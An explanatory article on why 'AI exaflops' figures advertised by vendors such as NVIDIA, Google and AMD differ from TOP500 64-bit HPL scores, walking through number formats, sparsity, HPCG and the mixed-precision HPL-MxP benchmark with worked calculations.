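# AI exaflops and TOP500 exaflops: how numerical precision changes claims about computing power

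## What the TOP500 measures and what the number of bits means

Two different figures for the speed of large computers share the name "exaflops". The TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November since 1993, lists the speed that each machine reached on a fixed test in 64-bit arithmetic. Companies that build machines for artificial intelligence usually advertise "AI exaflops", most often a theoretical maximum for arithmetic on numbers stored in far fewer bits. The advertised figure for a machine can be ten times its TOP500 figure, or more than a thousand times. Most of that gap comes from the difference in the number of bits.

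A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Dividing a job's size in FLOP by a machine's speed in FLOP/s gives the running time. One exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s, so a one-exaflop machine takes about 17 minutes to run a job of 10^21 FLOP. A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop, and a teraflop is a millionth. The step that dominates both neural networks and linear algebra is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. *Accumulation Bit-Width Scaling For Ultra-Low Precision Training Of Deep Networks* (2019) notes that this step counts as two operations.

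### From 64 bits to 4

A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold a fraction, or mantissa. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can get, and the fraction bits determine how precise it is (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*). The leading digit is always 1, so the formats don't store it, and FP64 gets 53 bits of precision from 52 stored fraction bits.

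The table lists the common formats and shows how each one stores 10/3. The range runs from the smallest positive number that a format can store at full precision to the largest.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Decimal digits (approx.) | Range | 10/3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1, 11, 52 | 16 | 2 × 10^-308 to 2 × 10^308 | 3.3333333333333335 |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 7 | 10^-38 to 3 × 10^38 | 3.33333325 |
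| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 3 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | 3.33398 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 2 | 10^-38 to 3 × 10^38 | 3.328125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.016 to 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 1 | 0.00006 to 57,344 | 3.5 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | under 1 | 1 to 6 | 3 |

FP16 and BF16 use their 16 bits differently. The number 100,000 is too large for FP16, while BF16 can store it, but only approximately, as 99,840. FP4, the extreme case, can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. These values are too few for almost any use on their own, so AI chips handle FP4 numbers in small blocks that share one 8-bit scale factor. A block of 16 takes 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number, and a block of 32 takes 4.25 bits per number, according to *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026).

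### Why fewer bits run faster

Binary long multiplication multiplies every bit of one number's mantissa by every bit of the other's. FP64 needs 53 × 53 = 2,809 of these one-bit products, and a hardware multiplier has a small circuit for each. The physical size of a multiplier therefore grows with the square of the mantissa width, a rule Google Cloud cites in explaining why it chose BF16 for its own AI chips. According to WikiChip, the count is 576 for FP32, 121 for FP16 and 64 for BF16. The E4M3 version of FP8 needs a 4 × 4 array, according to *The AetherFloat Family* (2026), and E5M2 needs 3 × 3, according to *Tenstorrent Wormhole Series Part 7*, an analysis of one AI chip's arithmetic. On this count, one FP64 multiplier takes up about as much space as 175 E4M3 multipliers.

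That overstates the gain for a whole arithmetic unit, which also has to add. *Training deep neural networks with low precision multiplications* (2014) reports the size of fixed-point units on a programmable chip. A unit with a 32-bit multiplier and a 32-bit accumulator (the part that keeps the running total) took 504 logic modules. Cutting the multiplier to 16 bits reduced this to 138, which is close to the fourfold reduction that the square rule predicts. Cutting the accumulator to 16 bits as well saved only ten more, because an adder's size grows in proportion to its width.

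Chip designers also decide how much silicon to give each format. Dongarra and colleagues list the peak speed of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip as 67 teraflops in FP64 and 989 in FP16. The B200, from the next generation, peaks at 40 and 2,250. The ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed therefore rose from about 15 to 56 in one generation, and peak FP64 speed fell.

Shorter numbers also move faster between memory and processor. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that currently leads the TOP500, uses processors that each draw about 4 terabytes a second from their fastest memory, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). That is half a trillion FP64 numbers a second at 8 bytes each, or 4 trillion one-byte numbers. For the many programs that spend their time waiting for data, the saving in bytes matters more than the smaller multiplier.

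### Which work needs 64 bits

If a program starts at zero in FP16 and keeps adding 1, the total stops growing at 2,048. Just above 2,048, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so 2,049 rounds back down to 2,048. The same thing happens in FP64, but only at about 9 × 10^15.

A simulation of weather or airflow has a milder form of this problem. It runs in many small time steps. Each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one and adds a small change to a much larger quantity. *RAPTOR* (2025), which presents a tool for finding the parts of a scientific program that can use fewer bits, describes FP64 as the traditional choice for keeping results accurate and stable across a wide range of problems.

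Neural networks tolerate low precision better. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications with weights fitted to noisy data, and a small error in one weight rarely changes the output much. They need range more than digits, which was the motive for BF16 according to *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020). Google Cloud reports that BF16 worked as well as FP32 across a wide range of models. Google was promoting its own chips, but the practice has since spread well beyond Google, and Dongarra and colleagues describe training that mixes FP8, BF16, FP16 and FP32. Running totals are still usually kept in a longer format. The 2014 experiments already paired short multipliers with longer accumulators, which is sensible because the FP16 counter stalls at 2,048.

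Scientific programs are also starting to use short number formats alongside long ones. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024), a survey, finds examples in fluid dynamics, weather and climate science, quantum chemistry and genomics. It estimates a possible gain of up to eight times for the most calculation-heavy programs, but finds that most scientific applications have barely used the approach. Dongarra's report on LineShine describes a turbulence simulation that stores its data in FP32 and keeps FP64 for the critical calculations.

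### The test behind the ranking

The TOP500 ranks machines by their performance on High Performance Linpack, or HPL, a descendant of a benchmark that the computer scientist Jack Dongarra introduced. The machine solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, one in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prescribes the method, LU factorisation with partial pivoting, and requires full 64-bit arithmetic, with no lower-precision shortcuts or software emulation. A companion test, HPL-MxP, allows lower precision.

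The method is the elimination taught in school algebra, applied to a very large system of equations. The program uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the others, then repeats this on the smaller system that remains. Pivoting means swapping rows before each removal so that the program divides by the largest coefficient available, which limits rounding errors. When k equations are left, removing an unknown takes about 2k² operations, because the program updates about k² coefficients with one multiplication and one subtraction each. Adding up these operations from k = n down to 1 gives a total of roughly 2/3 n³.

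Nobody counts operations while the machine runs. The formula fixes the credit in advance, and the score is that credit divided by the running time. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, write it as

Rmax = (2/3 n³ + smaller terms) / running time,

where Rmax is the best speed the machine achieved, and the one the TOP500 ranks by.

Dongarra reports that LineShine's run had n = 37,647,359. Two thirds of n³ is about 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP, and the smaller terms add less than one part in ten million. At 2.198 exaflops, the run must have taken about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours. Aurora, an American machine, solved a system with n = 28,773,888 at 1.012 exaflops. That run took 1.59 × 10^22 FLOP and a little under 4.4 hours, so LineShine did more than twice the work in nearly the same time.

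TOP500 lets each site choose n, up to the limit set by the machine's memory. LineShine's matrix had n² entries of 8 bytes each, which took up about 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. Large systems of equations help raise the score. Goto and colleagues explain that matrix multiplication dominates the early part of a run, when the remaining system is still big, while communication delays between processors show up towards the end.

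Rpeak is the theoretical 64-bit maximum, calculated without running a benchmark. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores at 1.55 gigahertz, so its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflops equals 128 operations per core per clock tick. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulator that runs on LineShine, lists 22,680 nodes at about 120.6 teraflops each, which gives the same total. LineShine's Rmax is about 80% of its Rpeak.

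### The November 2026 list

TOP500 (2026) announced its 68th list on November 16. The top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the lowest number on record. Five machines have reached an exaflop on HPL. The table below gives their HPL results in exaflops and, in the last column, their June HPCG results in petaflops. HPCG is a second test that uses a different kind of work.

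| Rank | Machine | Country | Rmax | Rpeak | Rmax / Rpeak | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 22.0 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 17.4 |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 14.1 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 5.6 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | none submitted |

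A ranking by Rpeak would put El Capitan first. The efficiency percentages in the table need some caution, because TOP500 (2026) calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock rate, and some processors can run faster than that for a while. The percentages also depend on what a run is compared with. Goto and colleagues report 78.8% efficiency for the same Aurora run that reaches 51% in the table, because they compare it with what a single node achieved on HPL (139 teraflops), while the table compares it with the theoretical maximum.

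The list covers only machines whose operators submit a result. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, a gap that may reflect who submits results as much as who owns such machines. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) that all 500 systems together reach 19.57 exaflops.

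### One machine, four totals

LineShine's peak speeds clearly show the effect of precision because the hardware is the same in every row. The figures come from Dongarra's report.

| Format | Peak per node | Peak of the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 120.6 teraflops | 2.7 exaflops |
| FP32 | 241.2 teraflops | 5.4 exaflops |
| FP16 | 482.4 teraflops | 11 exaflops |
| INT8 | 1,920 tera-operations | 40.2 exa-operations |

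Halving the number of bits doubles the speed at each step down to FP16, and going from FP16 to INT8 nearly quadruples it. (The INT8 total looks slightly low, because 1,920 tera-operations per second on each of 22,680 nodes would make 43.5 exa-operations per second.) INT8 numbers are integers, so the last row doesn't count floating-point operations. Calling LineShine a "40-exaflop machine" based on the INT8 total would credit it with twice the combined HPL speed of the whole TOP500 and about 18 times its own Rmax.

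### HPL is generous too

Even a measured 64-bit score overstates how fast a machine runs many scientific programs. Dense matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, so the arithmetic units stay busy. Many scientific programs instead work with sparse systems, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, HPCG, imitates these programs. LineShine also ranks first in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), with 22.0 petaflops, which is 1% of its HPL score.

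Memory speed explains most of the drop. A sparse calculation does only one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient it reads. A LineShine processor can read half a trillion FP64 numbers a second, which limits it to about one teraflop on such work, compared with a peak of 60.3. Its HPCG result is roughly half a teraflop per processor. Japan's Fugaku, whose processors have much more memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed, ranks ninth on HPL and third on HPCG, and its HPCG score is 3.6% of its HPL score.

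Real programs can reach an equally small share of peak performance. Dongarra reports that the CerebroSim brain simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, ran at 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 LineShine nodes. That is 1.1% of those nodes' FP64 peak of about 2.2 exaflops.

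## How an AI exaflops figure is built

A vendor calculates an AI exaflops figure by multiplying one chip's peak speed in a chosen format by the number of chips. If the vendor also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, the result doubles. The calculation doesn't require running a program or even finishing the machine. JUPITER, the German machine that ranks fifth on the TOP500, was still under construction when NVIDIA credited it with "over 90 exaflops" for AI training, in an announcement reproduced in Digiworld's *NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchip powers JUPITER*.

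The peak for one chip is itself a product. El Capitan runs on AMD's MI300A, which has 228 compute units and a peak clock rate of 2.1 gigahertz, according to the datasheet from AMD (2025). Slides by AMD (2024) on the closely related MI300X list 4,096 FP8 operations per unit per clock tick. Multiplying the three gives

228 × 4,096 × 2.1 × 10^9 ≈ 1.961 × 10^15 FLOP/s,

or 1,961 teraflops, which matches the FP8 peak on the MI300A datasheet. The TOP500's Rpeak comes from the same kind of multiplication, with FP64 operations per tick in place of FP8 ones.

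### What sparsity adds

Under 2:4 structured sparsity, at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a network must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and selects only the inputs that match them. For example, with the weights 0.5, 0, 0 and -2 and the inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2, a dense calculation does four multiplications and four additions. A sparse calculation multiplies 0.5 by 3 and -2 by 2, adds the results and gets the same answer, -2.5, in half the time. Vendors still count all eight operations, so the chip performs only half of the operations in a sparse peak figure.

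Trained networks don't normally have zeros in this pattern, so developers have to create them, typically by zeroing the two smallest weights in each group of four, then retraining to recover the lost accuracy. AMD's slides list the feature for FP16, BF16, FP8 and INT8, but not for FP64, and HPL could not use it anyway because its matrix is dense.

AMD's datasheet lists dense and sparse peaks side by side. NVIDIA lists only the sparse peaks for its H100 chip, marked with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's copy of NVIDIA's table, explains that the values without sparsity are half as large. A footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* says that AMD halved NVIDIA's published numbers before comparing them with its own.

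### The H100, format by format

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. The dense peaks in the table are half of NVIDIA's asterisked figures.

| Arithmetic | Peak, teraflops | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose circuits | 34 | |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 | 2.0 times |
| TF32 | 495 | 7.4 times |
| FP16 or BF16 | 990 | 2.0 times |
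| FP8 | 1,979 | 2.0 times |
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 2.0 times |

Tensor Cores are circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. Despite its name, TF32 uses only 19 bits, with the exponent of FP32 and the shorter fraction of FP16. The last figure in the table is 59 times the FP64 Tensor Core peak and 116 times the general-purpose FP64 peak.

Precision labels also need careful reading. NVIDIA advertises one petaflop of "single-precision" matrix multiplication on the H100, but that figure is for TF32 with sparsity (989 teraflops). Single precision normally means FP32, for which NVIDIA's table lists 67 teraflops.

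### JUPITER at 1, 40, 70 and 90 exaflops

JUPITER has both an HPL score and an AI figure, and the AI figure is easy to recalculate. Each of its "superchips" joins a 72-core processor to an H100 with 132 processing blocks (von St. Vieth, 2025, *JUPITER*). TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists 4,801,344 cores. Dividing by 204 (72 plus 132) gives exactly 23,536 superchips.

| JUPITER's speed | Exaflops |
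|---|---|
| HPL result | 1.000 |
| Rpeak | 1.226 |
| FP64 peak from NVIDIA's H100 table | 1.58 |
| FP16 peak, dense | 23.3 |
| FP8 peak, dense | 46.6 |
| FP8 peak, sparse | 93.2 |

NVIDIA's *Now Live*, published for JUPITER's inauguration, gives "up to 90 exaflops of AI performance" without specifying the numerical format. Only the machine's peak for FP8 with sparsity is that high. heise online's *Jupiter Booster* also attributes the figure to FP8 with sparsity.

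Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which runs JUPITER, has used lower numbers. Its *Current Status and Future Directions* (2024) lists more than 70 exaflops in FP8, which is above the dense peak and so still depends on sparsity. By December 2025 the centre was listing more than 40 (Jülich Supercomputing Centre, 2025), which is consistent with the dense peak.

JUPITER's AI figure of 93.2 exaflops is higher than its measured speed of 1.000 exaflops because of three factors that multiply together. Using the FP64 peak instead of the measured speed multiplies the figure by 1.6, switching from FP64 to FP8 multiplies it by 29.5, and counting sparsity multiplies it by 2. Precision therefore accounts for most of the gap, but the AI figure would be about a third as large without the other two factors.

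### Google's comparison with El Capitan

In April 2025 Google announced Ironwood, the seventh generation of its AI chip, the TPU. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) describes a pod of 9,216 tightly linked chips. At 4,614 teraflops per chip, the pod reaches 42.5 exaflops, which Google called "more than 24x" the computing power of El Capitan, then first on the TOP500. Google rounded El Capitan's speed to 1.7 exaflops; Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) gives 1.742, which makes the ratio 24.4. Google mentioned FP8 only in its chart captions.

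The comparison sets 8-bit arithmetic against 64-bit arithmetic, and a theoretical peak against a measured speed. Both mismatches favour Ironwood. Using El Capitan's theoretical peak (Rpeak) of 2.821 exaflops removes the second mismatch and cuts the ratio to 15.

Removing the first requires El Capitan's chip count. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11,340,000 cores, and each MI300A accounts for 252 of them (24 processor cores and 228 compute units), so the machine has 45,000 chips. At 1,961 teraflops each, its dense FP8 peak is 88.3 exaflops. For BF16, AMD lists a peak of 980.6 teraflops per chip, and The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) gives the pod's peak as 21.26 exaflops.

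| What the comparison uses | Ironwood pod | El Capitan | Pod / El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak against FP64 HPL result (Google's version) | 42.5 | 1.742 | 24 |
| FP8 peak against FP64 Rpeak | 42.5 | 2.821 | 15 |
| FP8 peak for both | 42.5 | 88.3 | 0.48 |
| BF16 peak for both | 21.3 | 44.1 | 0.48 |

In FP8, El Capitan's peak is about twice the pod's. With sparsity, it would be 176.5 exaflops, four times the pod's. Google could have made a good claim about individual chips, since one Ironwood has 2.4 times the FP8 peak of one MI300A. El Capitan is ahead of a single pod because it has nearly five times as many chips, but Google can link many pods together.

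TOP500 seems to count the matrix circuits in JUPITER's Rpeak but not in El Capitan's. By the same arithmetic, El Capitan's Rpeak comes to 62.7 teraflops per chip, close to the 61.3 that an MI300A reaches in FP64 without its matrix circuits and far below the 122.6 it reaches with them. JUPITER's comes to 52 teraflops per superchip, more than an H100 can reach without its Tensor Cores. If El Capitan's Rpeak included the matrix circuits, its HPL efficiency would be 33% instead of 64%, so the two machines' efficiency percentages aren't really comparable.

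In *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*, Buntz (2025) called Google's comparison "fundamentally misleading" and timed several formats on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100. FP16 multiplied large matrices about 15 times as fast as FP64, but FP64 was the fastest format for applying a function to each number separately. FP16 summed millions of numbers faster than FP64 but failed to return a valid total, probably because the sum grew too large for the format. Low-precision peaks describe matrix multiplication, and other operations may gain little or nothing from the shorter format.

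### A new format between generations

Google's next announcement, Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, lists 121 exaflops for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, with "nearly 3x" the computing performance of the previous generation's pod. Its text doesn't name a format. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists a peak of 12.6 petaflops per chip in FP4, which comes to 121 exaflops for 9,600 chips. The 42.5 exaflops for Ironwood, the previous generation, were in FP8.

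Gupta and Mugazambi give no FP8 peak for the new chip, but they write that FP4 doubles the throughput of its matrix unit, which implies about 6.3 petaflops per chip and 60 exaflops per pod in FP8. On that basis, the new pod is 1.4 times as fast as the old one for a customer who needs FP8. The "nearly 3x" is fair for a customer whose model works well in FP4, since Ironwood has no native FP4 and would have to run that model at its FP8 speed.

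They also describe a network that links over 134,000 of these chips and delivers "over 1.7K ExaFlops with near-linear scaling performance". Multiplying 134,000 by 12.6 petaflops gives 1,688 exaflops, so the advertised speed is just the sum of the chips' FP4 peaks, with nothing deducted for the losses that occur when many chips work together. Vahdat's target of 97% "goodput" doesn't account for those losses, because goodput is the share of time a machine spends on productive work, which it can do at a small fraction of its peak speed.

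The new peak is also harder to reach. An Ironwood chip reads 7.37 terabytes a second from its main memory, so it has to perform about 630 operations per byte to run at its peak. A TPU 8t chip reads 6.5 terabytes a second and has to perform about 1,930. FP4 partly offsets this by fitting two numbers in each byte, but the chip still has to perform about 970 operations per number. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon argue that energy and data movement now limit computing more than peak speed does.

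### Seven exaflops in one rack

The widest gap is between two figures for the same NVIDIA product. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced racks with up to 144 Rubin GPUs, "more than 7 exaflops of AI for science" and 5 petaflops of native FP64, which the hardware performs directly (NVIDIA, 2026). The AI figure is 1,400 times the FP64 figure.

NVIDIA's announcement doesn't state the format behind the 7 exaflops, but it is very probably FP4. The figure works out at 49 petaflops per GPU. The B200, from the previous generation, peaks at 2.25 petaflops in FP16, which suggests about 4.5 in FP8 and 9 in FP4 if speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. If the 49 petaflops are FP4, a Rubin GPU would be 5 times as fast as a B200. If they are FP8, it would be 11 times as fast.

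Smaller multipliers account for only part of the ratio. An FP64 multiplier needs about 700 times as many one-bit products as an FP4 multiplier, which leaves a factor of two that could come from extra silicon for AI arithmetic or from sparsity. The native FP64 speed is 35 teraflops per GPU, about half of the H100's 67.

NVIDIA presented the product as TOP500 supercomputing in a single rack. Only the 5 petaflops figure is relevant to that claim. At that rate, matching the Rpeak of LineShine, the top machine on the list, would take about 550 racks. Comparing the 7 exaflops figure with LineShine's HPL score of 2.198 exaflops would wrongly suggest that one rack is three times as fast as LineShine.

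Cloud companies now quote performance in zettaflops. Oracle (2025) advertised a cluster of "hundreds of thousands" of NVIDIA GPUs with a peak of up to 16 zettaflops, about 800 times the combined HPL speed of all 500 machines on the current TOP500. Since that means fewer than a million GPUs, each would need more than 16 petaflops, over four times the H100's sparse FP8 peak. This points to an FP4 figure, probably with sparsity.

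### Achieved speed and aggregate speed

Doug Eadline, who writes about supercomputing for the trade publication HPCwire, has objected to such totals for years. *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* (Eadline, 2023) responds to a news report that China had 197 exaflops of computing power. The entire June 2023 TOP500 totalled 5.24 exaflops, so China would have needed some 18,000 machines of average TOP500 speed. Addison Snell, an analyst consulted by Eadline, suggested that the Chinese figure probably covered the data centres of large internet companies and might count operations at lower precision.

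Eadline mainly argues that the speed a machine achieves differs from the sum of its chips' peak speeds. HPL needs the entire machine to work on one problem, and a single failed node can end the run. The sum doesn't show whether the chips can work together. Eadline compares it to adding up the horsepower of 900,000 cars to match a Saturn V rocket. He allows that adding up speeds can be reasonable when a job splits into independent parts, as in Folding@home, which runs simulations on volunteers' computers. By that standard, the sum is less misleading for a data centre that answers millions of separate chatbot requests than for one that trains a single large model across all its chips.

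A later TechRadar article, *How do these 'snort your coffee' numbers arise?*, quotes Eadline as calling "AI zetaFLOPS" silly when "no AI was run on this unfinished machine". He also criticizes the number formats, likening FP4 to a car stripped down to an engine and perhaps a seat, which has superb fuel economy but can't do most of what the original car could.

In *What Is an Exaflop?*, Merritt presents NVIDIA's case for the lower formats, writing that deep learning benefits more from many simple calculations than from fewer exact ones. Merritt compares using FP64 for AI to packing a whole closet for a weekend trip. Chips of the H100's generation can automatically choose FP8 where it is good enough.

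This is a sound reason to rate an AI machine in FP8 or FP4 if its users compute in that format, but it doesn't justify quoting a peak as if it were a result, or counting multiplications by zero. Merritt concedes much of Eadline's first point, writing that a system almost never reaches its theoretical peak and advising readers to ask whether an exaflop claim refers to Rmax or Rpeak. A team that trains a model on JUPITER in dense BF16 has a theoretical peak of 23.3 exaflops, a quarter of the sparse FP8 peak.

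### The clusters missing from the TOP500

The TOP500, by contrast, understates how much computing power exists, because most owners of large AI clusters don't submit results. heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* names Amazon, Google, Meta and Chinese operators as examples, and concludes that the list mainly reflects research machines. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud and internet companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Open Systems, a Russian technology publisher.

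Some of these clusters would rank very high. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computers, estimates that Meta's clusters of 24,000 H100s would each score just under one exaflop on HPL. JUPITER's result supports this estimate, since it comes to 42.5 teraflops per superchip, or 1.02 exaflops for 24,000 of them. Buntz reported in April 2025 that Colossus, a cluster belonging to the AI company xAI, had over 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs. If each GPU matched JUPITER's HPL speed per superchip, Colossus would reach 8.5 exaflops, nearly four times LineShine's score. That assumption is generous because a cluster of that size would lose more speed to communication, and newer chips can be slower in FP64.

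Readers would learn little about some of the missing machines from an HPL score, even if the owners submitted one. Google's Ironwood announcement lists no FP64 speed, and a Rubin rack's FP64 speed is a tiny fraction of its AI figure. After LineShine took first place in June 2026, experts told Reuters that the result didn't make it the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

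## Tests and techniques between low precision and 64-bit

HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, is a measured test whose results fall between HPL scores and vendors' AI figures. A machine solves a dense system of equations, as in HPL, but does most of the arithmetic at low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on it, compared with 1.809 on HPL and a theoretical FP8 peak of 88.3 exaflops.

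### How HPL-MxP works

HPL and HPL-MxP both begin by factorising the matrix into two triangular matrices, L and U. Triangular systems are easy to solve because one equation contains a single unknown, the next contains that one and one more, and so on. HPL factorises in FP64, while HPL-MxP factorises at low precision, which is much faster but gives a solution with only a few correct digits.

Iterative refinement recovers digits lost to low-precision arithmetic. For example, a program solving 3x = 10 might store 1/3 as only 0.33 in its low-precision step. Its first answer is 10 × 0.33 = 3.3, and 3 × 3.3 is 9.9, which is 0.1 short of 10. Multiplying this shortfall by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.033 and a new answer of 3.333. The shortfall is now 0.001, and another round gives 3.33333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though 1/3 is still stored as 0.33, because the program calculates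 the shortfall at high precision.

Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, recommend a more robust form of refinement called GMRES, which looks for the best combination of all the corrections so far. The low-precision L and U play the part of 0.33. With their help GMRES usually needs only a handful of rounds, while without them it took more than 700 on larger matrices. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid. The final answer x must also satisfy

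‖Ax − b‖ / ((‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n × ε) < 16,

where A is the matrix, b holds the right-hand sides of the equations, ε is 2^-53 (the rounding error of FP64) and the double bars stand for the size of a matrix or vector. HPL has the same limit. It loosens as n grows, and for Aurora's HPL-MxP run it allows a relative error of about 10^-7 in how well the answer fits the equations.

HPL-MxP doesn't require pivoting, the row swaps that keep HPL from dividing by small numbers. Skipping pivoting reduces communication between processors but works only on suitable matrices. Dongarra and Luszczek ran FP64 tests on random matrices with up to 46,340 unknowns. Without pivoting, the errors were 100 to 1,000 times larger at best and 100,000 times larger at worst. The benchmark therefore uses matrices with enlarged diagonal entries, which are the numbers the program divides by. These entries can be only moderately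 enlarged, because very large ones would make the solution predictable without most of the computation.

### What the score counts

The HPL-MxP score is HPL's operation count, 2/3 n³ plus smaller terms, divided by the total solution time, including refinement. Dongarra and Luszczek write that the results are "not the traditional flop/s", because different stages use different number formats. El Capitan's score of 16.7 exaflops means it solved its equations as fast as a machine running HPL's 64-bit operations at 16.7 exaflops would have, although it did very little of the work in FP64.

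In Aurora's mixed-precision run, the GPUs factorised the matrix in BF16 and the CPUs handled the FP64 corrections. Goto and colleagues report a matrix dimension of n = 57,693,696, twice that of Aurora's HPL run. Both matrices took up roughly 6.6 petabytes, because a BF16 entry needs two bytes and an FP64 entry needs eight. The mixed-precision run was credited with 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP, so at 11.64 exaflops it took about three hours. The HPL run was credited with an eighth as many FLOP in 4.4 hours.

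Those corrections involve little arithmetic. One round takes about 4n² operations, so even 50 rounds on Aurora's system of equations would take only about five millionths as many operations as the factorisation. The corrections take up a larger share of the time because the processors have to wait for one another in every round.

### Why the ratios differ

The HPL-MxP scores in the table come from *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), TOP500's announcement of the June list, except for Aurora's, which is a more exact figure from Goto and colleagues. Xinhua and ServerNews reported no new HPL-MxP scores with the November list.

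| Machine | HPL, exaflops | HPL-MxP, exaflops | HPL-MxP / HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.64 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

LineShine ranks first on HPL but fourth here. TOP500 attributes its low ratio of 3.6 to a design without dedicated low-precision accelerators. The machine's peak speeds support this explanation. Its FP16 peak is only four times its FP64 peak, so 3.6 is close to the highest ratio it could achieve in FP16. If it ran in FP16, it reached 72% of its FP16 peak, compared with 80% of its FP64 peak on HPL.

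El Capitan's BF16 peak is eight times its FP64 peak when the FP64 figure includes the matrix circuits. The machine reached 38% of its BF16 peak on HPL-MxP and 33% of its FP64 peak on HPL, so its HPL-MxP score is 9.2 times its HPL score.

A high ratio can also be a sign of weak FP64 performance. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has the highest ratio, at 24.4. It scored 3.3 exaflops on HPL-MxP in the November 2025 list, which implies an HPL score of only about 0.14 exaflops.

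### The case against 8-bit entries

Nearly all the computation is in the factorisation, so the score mostly reflects how fast a machine multiplies matrices in the shortest format allowed. Switching from FP16 to FP8 could nearly double the score without changing the problem or the final accuracy. Fast FP64 hardware barely raises the score. The test matrices are also well-behaved, so the benchmark leaves out the cases that are hardest for low-precision hardware.

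Entries using 8-bit arithmetic began to appear around November 2025, and the rules now set 16-bit floating point as the minimum. In September 2025, Dongarra and Luszczek had named FP16 as the minimum for L and U, although elsewhere in their paper they described the factorisation as "likely 16-bit or lower". The minimum also rules out LineShine's faster INT8 mode.

Dongarra and Luszczek defend the test by arguing that chip designers now put most of their gains into short formats, and that scientific users need to know how much of that gain they can use without losing accuracy. A similar argument on the HPL-MxP site is that science and AI are converging on the same hardware. This is convincing for programs that mostly solve well-behaved dense systems, but less so for training a neural network, which never corrects its answer to 64 bits, or for the sparse problems that HPCG imitates. Still,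 an HPL-MxP score is much better evidence than a vendor's peak figure, because a whole machine has to complete the run and get the right answer.

### Native FP64 is shrinking

Refinement works when a program can estimate an answer with little computation and then check it. But many programs need 64-bit arithmetic throughout, and recent NVIDIA chips offer less of it. The figures below for the three newer chips come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026), by the director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, Japan.

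| NVIDIA chip | Native FP64 peak, teraflops | Emulated FP64, teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | |
| B200 | 40 | |
| B300 | 1.2 | 135 (modelled) |
| Rubin | 33 | 200 (NVIDIA), 473 (modelled) |

The H100 figure is for its Tensor Cores, while Rubin's is for general-purpose circuits, on which the H100 reaches 34 teraflops. The two chips' general-purpose circuits therefore run FP64 at about the same speed, but Rubin's best FP64 speed is half the H100's. The B300 is a variant of the B200 that favours FP4 and has almost no FP64 capacity.

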